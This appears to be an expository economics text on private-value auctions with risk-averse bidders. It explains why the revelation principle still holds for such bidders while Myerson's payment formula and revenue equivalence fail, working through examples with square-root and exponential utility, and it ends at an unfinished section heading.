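# Risk-averse bidders and the revelation principle in private-value auctions

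## Private-value auctions and expected utility: the basic concepts

Auction theory studies how people bid for an object and which selling rules earn the seller the most. William Vickrey started the field in 1961. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) and Riley and Samuelson's *Optimal Auctions* (1981) derive the seller's best auction for a wide class of cases. Their main results concern risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their average gain.

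Bidding is a gamble because a bidder must choose her bid before she knows whether she will win or what her rivals will do. Many people would accept a somewhat smaller average gain in exchange for a surer one, and economists call them risk averse. The revelation principle still holds for such bidders, so whatever an equilibrium of any auction achieves, an auction in which bidders truthfully report their values achieves as well. But the classical formula for what bidders pay does not hold, so very different auctions are no longer guaranteed to earn the same revenue.

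### The sale and its rules

A seller with no other use for a single object offers it to n bidders. Each bidder knows her own value v, the most she would pay, and everybody else knows only the distribution F, with density f, from which v is drawn. Values are independent, so a bidder learns nothing about her rivals' values from her own.

Values are also private, meaning that each bidder knows what the object is worth to her and nobody else's information would change that. Myerson illustrates the restriction with a painting. The others may not know how much a bidder enjoys looking at it, or they may not know that she has found out whether it is an old master or a copy. The private-value model covers only the first case. Riley and Samuelson note that the model does not fit offshore oil leases, because a tract is worth the same to every company but the companies have different information about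 it.

First-price and second-price auctions recur throughout the theory. In both, the highest bidder wins and the losers pay nothing. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

The second-price auction is easy to play because a bidder can do no better than bid her value, whatever the others bid. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 considers bidding 0.6. If the best rival bid is below 0.6, she wins at the same price either way, and if it is above 0.8, she loses either way. If it lies between, say at 0.7, then by bidding 0.6 she loses the auction and misses a gain of 0.1. Bidding above 0.8 can only add cases in which she wins at a price above her value. In an ascending auction, the last remaining bidder likewise pays roughly what the runner-up was willing to pay.

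In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her value gains nothing, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on how she expects the others to bid. The usual prediction is a Bayesian equilibrium (or Bayes-Nash equilibrium), in which each bidder has a plan that sets a bid for every value she might have, and no bidder could do better on average by changing only her own plan. Hartline (2016), a textbook manuscript on mechanism design, works out the simplest case, with two risk-neutral bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. If one bidder bids half her value, the other, with value v, wins with probability 2x when she bids x ≤ ½, and her average gain is (v − x)·2x. This is largest at x = v/2, so both bidding half their values is an equilibrium.

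### Truthful reporting and willingness to take part

In a direct mechanism, each bidder only reports her value, and the rules determine the winner and the payments from these reports. Such a mechanism can be truthful in a weaker or a stronger sense.

Bayesian incentive compatibility means that truthful reporting is each bidder's best choice on average, given that the others report truthfully. An example for the two uniform bidders is the rule that the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. The rule halves her report just as she would have halved her value when bidding in a first-price auction. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that truthful reporting is best whatever the others report, as in the second-price auction. The halving rule is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible, because a bidder with value 0.8 who knew that her rival had reported 0.2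 could report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of 0.4.

Bidders must also be willing to take part. Interim individual rationality requires that each bidder, knowing her own value but not the outcome, expects at least as much utility from taking part as from staying out. Ex post individual rationality requires that a truthful bidder never has a net loss once the outcome is known.

The all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays her bid, satisfies interim but not ex post individual rationality. With two risk-neutral bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the equilibrium bid is v²/2. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins with probability 0.8, so her expected gain is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 and she is willing to enter. With probability 0.2, however, she loses the auction and still pays 0.32. The first-price auction satisfies both conditions.

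Myerson imposes only the interim condition. Fu, Hartline and Hoy (2018), in *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents*, impose the ex post condition by admitting only auctions in which losers pay nothing and winners pay at most their bids. When the seller and bidders are all risk-neutral, this stricter condition does not reduce the seller's maximum expected revenue, because some optimal auction satisfies it, but it does when bidders are risk-averse.

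### Utility and risk aversion

The standard model of risk attitudes comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. Levin (2006) sets out its axioms in *Choice under Uncertainty*. The contentious one is independence, which requires that a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefer a mixture of A and any third gamble to a mixture of B and that third gamble in the same proportions. A person whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy this axiom acts as if she ranked gambles by the expected value of a function u of money, called her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

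Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number changes none of her choices. One can therefore set u(0) = 0. It is convenient in an auction to let u measure the utility of her net gain, with the wealth she brought along already built into its shape. Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v (type v, for short) wins, b(v) her payment if she wins and a(v) her payment if she loses. Her expected utility is then

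U(v) = Q(v)·u(v − b(v)) + (1 − Q(v))·u(−a(v)).

In a first-price auction a(v) is zero, while in an all-pay auction a(v) equals b(v). In some auctions, such as the second-price auction, the payment also depends on rivals' bids, so calculating expected utility requires averaging u over that variation too. *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) treats this form of utility as the case most studied in the literature. The revenue-maximising auction in that paper may charge losers.

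A bidder is risk averse if she always likes receiving the average of a gamble for certain at least as much as the gamble itself. This is equivalent to her utility function u being concave, meaning that each further unit of money adds no more utility than the last. Levin's example compares a gamble that pays 1 or 3 with equal chance to a certain 2. With u(x) = √x, the gamble's expected utility is (1 + 1.732)/2 = 1.366, which is the utility of a certain 1.87. This amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and she would give up 0.13 of the average to avoid the risk. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the certainty equivalent is 1.57, and she would give up 0.43.

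Suppose we add 10 to both prizes, so that the gamble pays 11 or 13. Under the square root, the sacrifice shrinks from 0.13 to 0.02. Under the exponential, it stays at 0.43, as it would for any added sum. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, explains the difference. It goes back to Kenneth Arrow and to *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt 1992, a reprint of a 1964 article). For the square root, the coefficient is 1/(2x), which falls as the bidder gets richer, so the function has decreasing absolute risk aversion. For the exponential, it is 1 at every level, so the function has constant absolute risk aversion.

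Exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion, is popular largely because it makes the algebra easy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* notes that some may find decreasing absolute risk aversion more plausible, since it makes richer people take larger risks. Constant absolute risk aversion is convenient in auctions because an entry fee lowers every outcome by the same amount, so paying it does not change how a bidder ranks her options in the rest of the auction.

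### The risk-neutral benchmark

Now let u(x) = x. We compare all later results with Myerson's results for this case. The derivation of Myerson's results is short, so we include it.

Write p(v) for the bidder's expected payment, Q(v)b(v) + (1 − Q(v))a(v). Her expected utility becomes U(v) = vQ(v) − p(v). If type v reports some other value z, she wins with probability Q(z) and pays p(z) on average, which leaves her vQ(z) − p(z), or U(z) + (v − z)Q(z). Truthful reporting is best only if U(v) is at least that large for every v and z. Using this once in each direction, for v above z, gives

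(v − z)Q(z) ≤ U(v) − U(z) ≤ (v − z)Q(v).

Comparing the two ends shows that Q must not fall as v rises: a higher value can never mean a lower chance of winning. Letting z approach v shows that U grows at exactly the rate Q(v). So U(v) is U(0) plus the integral of Q from 0 to v, and if the lowest type gains nothing,

p(v) = vQ(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(z) dz.

The integral is the information rent, the gain a bidder must keep so that she does not pretend to have a lower value. Conversely, any nondecreasing Q, together with these expected payments, makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

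Revenue equivalence follows because p depends only on Q. Two auctions that allocate the object in the same way and give the lowest type the same utility earn the same expected revenue.

The seller's average income from one bidder is the average of p(v) over F. Integrating by parts turns this into the average of φ(v)Q(v), where

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

is the virtual value. The subtracted term is the price of the rents. Letting type z win a little more often raises the rent of every type above z, and those types make up a share 1 − F(z) of the population. Expected revenue is thus the expected virtual value of the winner, and a seller who wants the most of it should hand the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keep it if none is positive.

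A distribution is regular if φ rises with v. If all bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value, and a second-price auction with a reserve price (minimum bid) r satisfying φ(r) = 0 is optimal for the seller. This reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. If φ falls over some range, ranking bidders by φ would violate the requirement that Q never fall as v rises. Myerson's solution then treats a range of values alike and breaks ties by lottery.

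For the two uniform bidders, F(v) = v, so φ(v) = 2v − 1. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the higher value wins, so Q(v) = v and the payment formula gives an expected payment of v² − v²/2 = v²/2. This averages 1/6 over [0,1], so expected revenue from the two bidders is 1/3. In the first-price auction, a bidder pays v/2 with probability v, so the expected payment is again v²/2. In the all-pay auction, a bidder pays v²/2 whether or not they win.

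The best reserve solves 2r − 1 = 0, so r = ½. Hartline computes the revenue in three cases:

| Values | Probability | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both below ½ | 1/4 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both above ½ | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The total is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, which is 25% more than 1/3. To earn this, the seller must sometimes refuse to sell to a person who would have paid. Riley and Samuelson explain why a small reserve always raises revenue. A reserve of r lowers revenue only when both values fall below it, which happens with probability r², and the average loss is then r/3. It raises revenue when exactly one value falls below it, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r), and the average gain is then r/2. Revenue is therefore 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3, which rises at first and peaks at r = 1/2. With a single bidder, a reserve of 1/2 serves as a posted price and earns 1/4, whereas a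 seller committed to always selling would earn nothing.

### Where linear utility comes in

The derivation used risk neutrality in one step, when it replaced b(v) and a(v) with their average p(v). As Fu and colleagues put it, for risk-neutral bidders only the probability of winning and the expected payment are relevant. For a given expected payment, how it is split between winning and losing does not affect their expected utility.

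Riley and Samuelson's "sad loser" auction shows how much a bidder's possible gains and losses can differ between two auctions with the same expected payment. Two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1] can each pay an entry fee of ¼ to submit a bid. The higher bidder gets the object and pays nothing more, while the lower bidder forfeits her bid. The auction has an equilibrium in which bidders with values below ½ stay out and the seller's expected revenue is 5/12. A bidder with value 0.9 bids 2.8. She has a 90% chance of winning and gaining 0.65, and otherwise she loses 3.05. In a first-price auction with a reserve of ½, she would bid 0.59 and either gain 0.31 or lose nothing. In both auctions, her expected payment is 0.53 and her expected gain is 0.28.

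A risk-neutral bidder values the first-price and sad-loser auctions equally. If her utility is instead 1 − e^(−x), her expected utility is 0.24 in the first-price auction and −1.58 in the sad-loser auction, so she would not enter the sad-loser auction.

Myerson relies on the same indifference when he drops the assumption of independent values. In his example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and a bidder with a value of 10 believes that her rival also has 10 with probability two thirds. In the seller's best auction, she gains 15 if the rival's value is 10 and loses 30 if it is 100. Her average gain is zero, so she is willing to take part, and the seller collects the full value of the object, 70 on average. Myerson remarks that the best auctions might be less extreme with risk-averse bidders. For any strictly concave u, a bet with an average of zero is worse than no bet, so the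 low-value bidder would not enter this auction.

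## Why the revelation principle survives risk aversion

Myerson's payment formula replaces uncertain payments with their average, which is valid only when bidders are risk-neutral. The revelation principle doesn't need that step. Under the revelation principle, for any Bayesian equilibrium of any auction, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every combination of values leads to the same winner and payments as in the original equilibrium. If the original outcome is partly random, the direct mechanism gives each outcome the same probability.

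The revelation principle lets a seller looking for the best auction search among direct mechanisms alone, instead of comparing every possible game, with any number of bidding rounds, entry fees or consolation prizes.

### The proof

Take an auction with any rules at all. Each bidder sends a message, which may be a sealed bid or a complete plan for when to drop out of an ascending auction. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v sends the message s(v). (The function s may differ from bidder to bidder.)

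The seller now replaces this auction with a direct mechanism, in which she asks each bidder to report a value. For each bidder who reports z, the seller enters the message s(z) that a bidder with value z would have sent in the original auction. She then applies the original rules to these messages.

Suppose the others report truthfully, and a bidder with value v considers reporting z. The seller enters s(z) for her and, for her rivals, exactly the messages they would have sent in the original equilibrium. So she faces the same lottery over winning and paying that she would have faced in the original auction had she sent s(z) herself. Let L(m) be the lottery that message m brings her when her rivals stick to their equilibrium messages, and let W(L, v) be the expected utility that type v gets from a lottery L. Because s(v) is her equilibrium message,

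W(L(s(v)), v) ≥ W(L(m), v) for every message m.

The message s(z) is one of these m, so W(L(s(v)), v) ≥ W(L(s(z)), v). The left side is her expected utility from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her expected utility from reporting z. No false report can therefore increase her expected utility. This holds for every bidder and every value, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), makes the same argument with a trustworthy mediator in place of the seller. Each person confidentially reports her private information to the mediator, who works out what she would have done with it. A person who lied to the mediator would in effect be lying to herself, and in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

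The direct mechanism also gives bidders fewer ways to deviate. In the original auction, a bidder could send any message, including one that no type sends in equilibrium. In the direct mechanism, she can only choose among the messages that types send in equilibrium. If a type randomizes her bid in equilibrium, the seller draws the bid for her with the same probabilities. Each bid she might draw is at least as good for her as any other bid, so the proof still holds.

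The proof does not depend on the shape of u, which may be a straight line, a square root or anything else. The function W only has to rank lotteries, and the same lotteries appear in both games, so the ranking that kept type v from sending s(z) also keeps her from reporting z. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, state the theorem for people who maximise the expected value of any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function over outcomes, without mentioning risk neutrality.

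The proof requires that a bidder care only about the final lottery. If she enjoyed outbidding a rival, or hated working out a bid, letting the seller bid for her would change her utility. The proof also requires that her beliefs be about her rivals' values. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the theorem would fail if she instead held beliefs about the others' messages, because those beliefs apply to only one game and a new game has new messages.

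In their example of people who judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome, there is also no direct mechanism that gives the same result as the original one. These people guard against every strategy that a rival might reasonably use. When a rival has several such strategies, a direct mechanism has to pick one for him, which changes the worst case that the others fear. This problem does not arise for bidders who maximise expected utility.

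### Origins

The principle grew out of work on voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that no significant voting system in which chance plays no role can rule out strategic voting. His proof uses game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes, and asks when every player is sure to have a dominant strategy. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first version of the principle.

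The revelation principle also holds for dominant strategies. Suppose s(v) is type v's best message whatever messages the others send. In the direct mechanism, bidders report their types and the seller enters the corresponding messages for them. Reporting truthfully is then best whatever the others report, since s(v) is best against any messages the seller enters for them. A second-price auction is the same as its direct mechanism, because s(v) = v.

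Dominant strategies are rare, and auctions in which bidders must guess their rivals' bids need the Bayesian version of the revelation principle. Several economists found it independently in the late 1970s. Myerson lists Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, Harris and Townsend, Bengt Holmström, Robert Rosenthal and himself, and he names Robert Aumann's 1974 work as a source alongside Gibbard's. His own version goes back to a July 1977 discussion paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, which a journal published in 1979.

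Harris and Townsend (1981), in *Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, saw Myerson's paper only after writing an early version of their own. They allow for several rounds, in which people watch each other's moves and revise their beliefs. The reasoning still applies because a person can act throughout as though her private information were different. In equilibrium she does not want to, so she must prefer the outcome meant for her own information to the outcome meant for any other private information she could have had. Harris and Townsend call this property self-selection and also prove the converse, that for any feasible allocation with this property, there is a direct mechanism that achieves it.

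Self-selection can show that no auction produces a given result. Suppose a seller wants the bidder with the highest value to win and pay that value in full, while the losers pay nothing. A truthful bidder gains nothing even if she wins, so her expected utility is u(0) = 0. If she reports slightly less than her value, she still has a good chance of winning and keeps the difference, so her expected utility is positive. Truthful reporting is therefore not optimal in this direct mechanism, and by the revelation principle no other auction has an equilibrium with this result. The argument holds for every increasing u, so risk aversion alone does not let the seller take the whole value in this way.

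Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often misread the principle as a sufficient condition for getting a result when it is only a necessary one. The direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium, but it may have others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in all environments only if the designer assumes that the players choose her favourite equilibrium.

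### What a direct mechanism has to specify

Risk-averse bidders care about more than their average payment, so a direct mechanism for them has to specify more than the win probability Q(z) and the average payment p(z) for each report z.

Maskin and Riley apply the principle to such bidders. They start from rules that fix each bidder's chance of winning and her payments as functions of everybody's reports. The payments may also depend on a random draw. A bidder knows only her own report, so what matters to her is the lottery that remains when her rivals' reports are still unknown. The triple (Q, b, a) describes it. Since the payments b(z) after a win and a(z) after a loss may both be random variables, the mechanism must give the whole distribution of each. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if, for all v and z,

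Q(v)·E[u(v − b(v))] + (1 − Q(v))·E[u(−a(v))] ≥ Q(z)·E[u(v − b(z))] + (1 − Q(z))·E[u(−a(z))],

where E averages over the randomness in the payments. The bidder's true value v appears on both sides, because a false report changes her lottery but not what the object is worth to her.

The seller in the model is risk neutral, so unlike the bidders, she cares only about average payments. Her revenue from each bidder is the average of Q(v)b(v) + (1 − Q(v))a(v).

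If all bidders have the same utility function and draw their values from the same distribution, one triple (Q, b, a) is enough for all of them. Maskin and Riley argue this for two bidders. If the best auction treats the two differently, swapping their roles gives another auction that earns just as much, and the seller can toss a coin to choose between them. Truthful reporting is optimal in both auctions, so it is still optimal for bidders who report before the toss. This step works for risk-averse bidders because expected utility is linear in probabilities, whether or not u is linear in money.

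Two auctions for two bidders with uniform values on [0,1] show why average payments are not enough to determine how risk-averse bidders report. In a second-price auction, a bidder who reports z against a truthful rival wins with probability z. If she wins, she pays her rival's report, which is uniform on [0,z] and averages z/2. Under the halving rule, she also wins with probability z but pays exactly z/2. The two auctions have the same Q, the same average payment after a win and no payment after a loss. Each report therefore gives a risk-neutral bidder the same expected payoff in both auctions, and she reports truthfully in both.

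Now let u(x) = √x. The second-price auction remains truthful, since bidding one's value is best whatever the rival does. Under the halving rule, type v's expected utility from reporting z is z·√(v − z/2), which is largest at z = 4v/3, or at z = 1 if v is above ¾. A bidder with value 0.6 would report 0.8, because the higher chance of winning is worth more to her than the extra 0.1 she pays if she wins. A seller who recorded only Q and the average payments could not tell that the second-price auction is truthful and the halving rule is not.

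The same problem arises when the mechanism is randomised. In algorithmic mechanism design, a mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises a bidder's average gain over the mechanism's random choices, and universally truthful if honesty is best whatever those choices turn out to be. Fu and colleagues point out that a risk-averse bidder may misreport in a mechanism that is truthful in expectation for risk-neutral bidders, while her attitude to risk does not change her behaviour in a universally truthful one.

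### A worked example: paying two thirds of one's report

Two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1], and both have u(x) = √x. In the equilibrium of the first-price auction, each bids two thirds of her value, as derived in the analysis of first-price auctions. Applying the proof above to this equilibrium gives a direct mechanism in which the higher report wins, the winner pays two thirds of her own report, and the loser pays nothing. In the triple's notation, Q(z) = z, b(z) = 2z/3 with certainty, and a(z) = 0.

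One can check directly that truth is optimal. Against a truthful rival, type v's expected utility from reporting z is

z·√(v − 2z/3).

This makes sense as long as 2z/3 ≤ v. A higher report would bring a loss whenever she won, and no increasing utility function with u(0) = 0 makes that attractive. Maximising the expression is the same as maximising its square, vz² − 2z³/3, and the derivative of the square is

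2vz − 2z² = 2z(v − z).

It is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v, so the best report is z = v.

The same calculation for a risk-neutral bidder gives a different answer. Her average gain from reporting z against a truthful rival is z(v − 2z/3), whose derivative is v − 4z/3, so she does best to report 3v/4. For a bidder with value 0.6, three possible reports compare as follows:

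| Report | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Average gain | Expected utility with u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.246 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.268 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.237 |

The risk-neutral bidder prefers to report 0.45. The risk-averse bidder reports 0.60, giving up some average gain for a better chance of winning. Because the seller enters two thirds of every report as a bid, reporting 0.45 is the same as bidding 0.30 in the first-price auction. That is half the risk-neutral bidder's value, which is what she would bid herself.

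The mechanism is thus truthful only for the utility function the seller assumed when she wrote the rule. For risk-neutral bidders, she would have to replace two thirds with one half. The rules of the first-price auction do not depend on a utility function, because each bidder works out her own bid. In the direct mechanism the seller does that calculation, so she must know what the bidder knows, including u and the bidder's beliefs about her rival. A seller who does not know the distribution of values therefore cannot write the rule.

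The revelation principle does not require all bidders to share one utility function. Dasgupta and colleagues let each person report all relevant information about herself, including her preferences. If bidders differ in their attitudes to risk and each knows only her own, a bidder's type consists of her value and her utility function, and she reports both in the direct mechanism.

### Willingness to take part, and losses

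Both participation conditions carry over to the direct mechanism. Maskin and Riley let every bidder send a null message, with which she neither wins nor pays, so that the seller cannot demand unlimited payments. Her equilibrium message must be at least as good for her as the null message, so every type has an expected utility of at least u(0) = 0. A truthful bidder in the direct mechanism faces the same lottery and so has the same expected utility, which means interim individual rationality holds there too.

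Ex post individual rationality also carries over, because truthful reporting produces the same winner and payments as the original equilibrium for every combination of values and every random draw. If no bidder ends with a loss in the original equilibrium, no truthful bidder ends with one in the direct mechanism. In the example, the winner keeps a third of her value and the loser pays nothing.

The guarantee covers only truthful bidders. A bidder with value 0.4 who reported 0.9 and won would pay 0.6 and lose 0.2. She could have lost the same amount in the first-price auction by bidding 0.6.

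Losses in the original equilibrium also carry over to the direct mechanism. For instance, the direct version of the all-pay auction still charges truthful bidders who lose.

A seller who must not leave any bidder with a loss in equilibrium can therefore still search only among direct mechanisms, provided she also requires that b(v) never exceeds v and a(v) is never positive.

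## How concave utility changes the incentive constraint

Myerson derived his payment formula by comparing an honest report with a false one. The same comparison works for any increasing utility function u, but it gives a different formula when bidders are risk-averse.

### The envelope condition

Suppose that b(v) and a(v) are certain amounts. A bidder with value v who reports z wins with probability Q(z) and then gains v − b(z). If she loses, she ends with −a(z), just as an honest type z would. So she differs from an honest type z only in being v − z better off when she wins, and her expected utility from the false report is

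U(z) + Q(z)·[u(v − b(z)) − u(z − b(z))].

Truthful reporting is best only if U(v) is at least this large for every v and z. Using this once in each direction, for v above z, gives

Q(z)·[u(v − b(z)) − u(z − b(z))] ≤ U(v) − U(z) ≤ Q(v)·[u(v − b(v)) − u(z − b(v))].

Now divide by v − z and let z approach v. Wherever Q and b are continuous, the two outer terms have the same limit, so

U′(v) = Q(v)·u′(v − b(v)).

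This is the envelope condition. For a risk-neutral bidder u′ is 1, and the condition reduces to U′(v) = Q(v).

Hon-Snir (2001), in *Utility Equivalence in Auctions*, proves a general version for any auction format and any smooth increasing u, even when bidders differ. She shows that U never falls and never jumps, so it is the integral of its slope. If the payment after a win is uncertain, as in a second-price auction, the average of u′ over that payment replaces u′(v − b(v)).

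The first-price auction with u(x) = √x and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1] satisfies the envelope condition. Each bidder bids two thirds of her value, so her expected utility is U(v) = v·√(v/3), which has slope 0.866·√v. The right-hand side of the condition is v·1/(2√(v/3)), which also equals 0.866·√v.

The factor Q(v) appears because a slightly higher value helps a bidder only if she wins. The factor u′(v − b(v)) appears because the gain adds to the surplus a winner already has, and since u is concave, the gain is worth less to her when that surplus is large. The payment after a loss does not appear, because a loser's utility does not depend on her value for the object.

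### Slowing the growth of the rent

The seller can therefore make the information rent grow more slowly without changing anyone's chance of winning. She charges a bidder less for winning, which lowers u′(v − b(v)), and more for losing, which offsets the bidder's utility gain from the lower price.

Take a bidder with value 0.5 who wins half the time and has u(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The seller wants to leave her an expected utility of exactly zero. Three of the ways to do so are:

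| Payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Average payment | U′ at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 0.452 |
| 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.409 |

The first row is full insurance, since the bidder ends with zero whether she wins or loses. In the last row, the seller collects 0.017 less from this type on average, because a risk-averse bidder has to be compensated for bearing risk. In return, the seller can leave less expected utility to higher types. A bidder with value 0.6 who reported 0.5 would get an expected utility of 0.048 under the first row and 0.039 under the last.

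A small amount of risk costs the seller little relative to how much it lowers U′. Doubling the cut in the winning price, as from the second row to the third, nearly quadruples the seller's loss on this type but only about doubles the fall in U′.

Maskin and Riley explain the idea with an eager buyer and a reluctant one. The seller worries that the eager buyer will bid low. If low bids carry risk, and more of it for the eager buyer, he will prefer to bid high, and the seller will gain more from him than she loses on the reluctant buyer. In the last row of the table, the payoffs from winning and losing differ by 0.37 for the honest bidder with value 0.5, but by 0.47 for the bidder with value 0.6 who imitates her.

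Risk helps the seller screen bidders only because the object and money are substitutes in u(v − b). A bidder who values the object more therefore has less use for another dollar after winning. Maskin and Riley also consider a buyer whose utility is v − c(t) when she wins and −c(t) when she loses, where t is her payment and c is convex. She dislikes uncertain payments, but the object adds v to her utility whatever she pays, so U′(v) = Q(v), as under risk neutrality. Risk then doesn't help the seller screen, and the best auction fully insures her.

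### Why payoff and revenue equivalence fail

Integrating the envelope condition gives

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(z)·u′(z − b(z)) dz.

With risk-neutral bidders, only Q and U(0) appear on the right-hand side, so two auctions with the same Q and U(0) give each type the same utility. This result, called payoff equivalence, fails here because b also appears on the right-hand side.

Another problem for revenue equivalence is that, even if two auctions give a bidder the same utility, she will pay more on average in the one that exposes her to less risk. Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues note that sellers can earn more from risk-averse bidders than from risk-neutral ones by exploiting their risk aversion. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, remark that details like the pricing rule can have first-order effects when bidders are risk-averse.

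Hon-Snir proves that Myerson's equivalence holds only for risk-neutral bidders, so it fails for any concave utility function that isn't linear. In her version, the equivalence holds for a bidder if, whenever two auctions give the bidder the same win probabilities, the difference between the bidder's expected utilities in the two is the same for every value the bidder might have.

Her counterexample needs just one bidder. Whatever the bidder reports, she gets the object with probability 1/k. She pays z if she gets it and receives 1 if she does not. Her report changes nothing, so she has no reason to lie, and a large enough k makes her willing to take part. Now compare this with the same rules at a price of zero. The win probability is 1/k in both, and the price z costs a bidder with value v an expected utility of

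(1/k)·[u(v) − u(v − z)].

Myerson's equivalence would require the expected utility a bidder loses by paying z, [u(v) − u(v − z)]/k, to be the same for every value v. Suppose k = 2 and z = 0.4. A risk-neutral bidder loses 0.2 whatever her value. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a bidder with value 0 loses 0.246 and a bidder with value 1 loses 0.090. If the loss is the same across values for every price z, then differentiating with respect to z shows that u′(v − z) is the same for every v. The slope of u is then constant, so the bidder is risk neutral.

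### The equivalence that survives for constant absolute risk attitude

Hon-Snir also finds a weaker equivalence for bidders whose ratio −u″/u′ is constant. She calls this constant absolute risk attitude because it covers risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving bidders.

For the exponential u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), marginal utility is u′(x) = 1 − u(x). Write Uₗ(v) for the part of a bidder's expected utility that comes from losing, (1 − Q(v))·u(−a(v)), so that the part from winning is U(v) − Uₗ(v). The envelope condition becomes

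U′(v) = Q(v) − U(v) + Uₗ(v).

The payment b has dropped out, and solving the equation gives

U(v) = e^(−v)·U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ e^(−(v−z))·[Q(z) + Uₗ(z)] dz.

Two auctions therefore give this bidder the same expected utility at every value if they have the same Q, the same U(0) and the same expected utility from losing. Hon-Snir proves the converse with the same one-bidder auctions as before, so even the weaker equivalence fails for every bidder outside this class. Both results hold even if a bidder does not know how many others will take part.

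In auctions where losers pay nothing, Uₗ is zero, so the extra requirement is met automatically. With uniform values and two bidders with exponential utility, the formula gives U(v) = v − 1 + e^(−v) in both the first-price and the second-price auction. A bidder with value 0.8 gets 0.249 from either. Hon-Snir credits this indifference to Matthews's *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* (1987), and credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with extending it to auctions in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, the fourth-highest and so on.

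The all-pay auction shows why the extra requirement matters. It has the same Q and the same U(0), but losers also pay their bids. A bidder with value 0.8 bids about 0.33 and gets an expected utility of about 0.22.

Auctions that give a bidder equal utility can give the seller different revenue. A bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.427 if she wins the first-price auction and 0.4 on average if she wins the second-price auction. She is indifferent between the two because she is willing to pay the extra 0.027 to avoid uncertainty about the price.

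Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, buyers are no longer indifferent, and Matthews finds that they prefer the second-price auction. With u(x) = √x, a bidder with value 0.6 gets an expected utility of 0.310 there and 0.268 in the first-price auction. The envelope condition explains the gap. A second-price winner sometimes keeps almost nothing because the runner-up's bid was close to hers, and under the square root her marginal utility is then very high. Her average marginal utility is therefore higher than that of the first-price winner, who always keeps a third of her value, so her rent grows faster with her value.

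### What Q still determines

Part of the classical result comes back if losers pay nothing and the winner's payment is a fixed function of her value. Then U(v) = Q(v)·u(v − b(v)). Differentiating this and setting the result equal to Q(v)·u′(v − b(v)) leaves

Q′(v)·u(v − b(v)) = Q(v)·b′(v)·u′(v − b(v)).

The left side is a bidder's gain from reporting a value slightly too high, which gives her a slightly better chance of getting u(v − b). The right side is her loss from paying slightly more whenever she wins. The two sides are equal when she reports her true value.

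Given Q and the payment of the lowest type who can win, this equation determines b, so two such auctions with the same Q earn the same revenue. For example, an auction in which the winner pays 80% of her bid earns the same revenue as the first-price auction, because everyone bids 25% more. The result does not cover the second-price auction, because the winner's payment depends on a rival's bid.

Unlike Myerson's formula, the equation contains u. Solving it for b′ gives (Q′/Q)·u(v − b)/u′(v − b). For a risk-neutral bidder, the last ratio equals her gain v − b, and for any concave u with u(0) = 0 it is at least that large. So from the same starting point, a risk-averse bidder's payment rises at least as fast as a risk-neutral bidder's. Pease and Whitmeyer explain that a higher bid is safer. It leaves her with less when she wins but makes her lose less often, so its possible payoffs are less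 spread out than those of a lower bid.

If losers may also pay, the same differentiation gives

Q′·[u(v − b) − u(−a)] = Q·b′·u′(v − b) + (1 − Q)·a′·u′(−a).

There is now one equation for two payment schedules, a and b. After fixing Q, the seller can still choose a, within the limits set by participation, and the equation then determines b. The choice of a sets how much risk each type bears, which would not affect revenue if bidders were risk-neutral.

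The best Q may change too. Baisa (2017), *Auction design without quasilinear preferences*, studies risk-averse bidders for whom the object is a normal good, meaning they will pay more for it as they get richer. He finds that auctions which always sell to the highest bidder no longer maximise revenue, and the seller earns more by giving many bidders some chance of winning.

### When the local condition is enough

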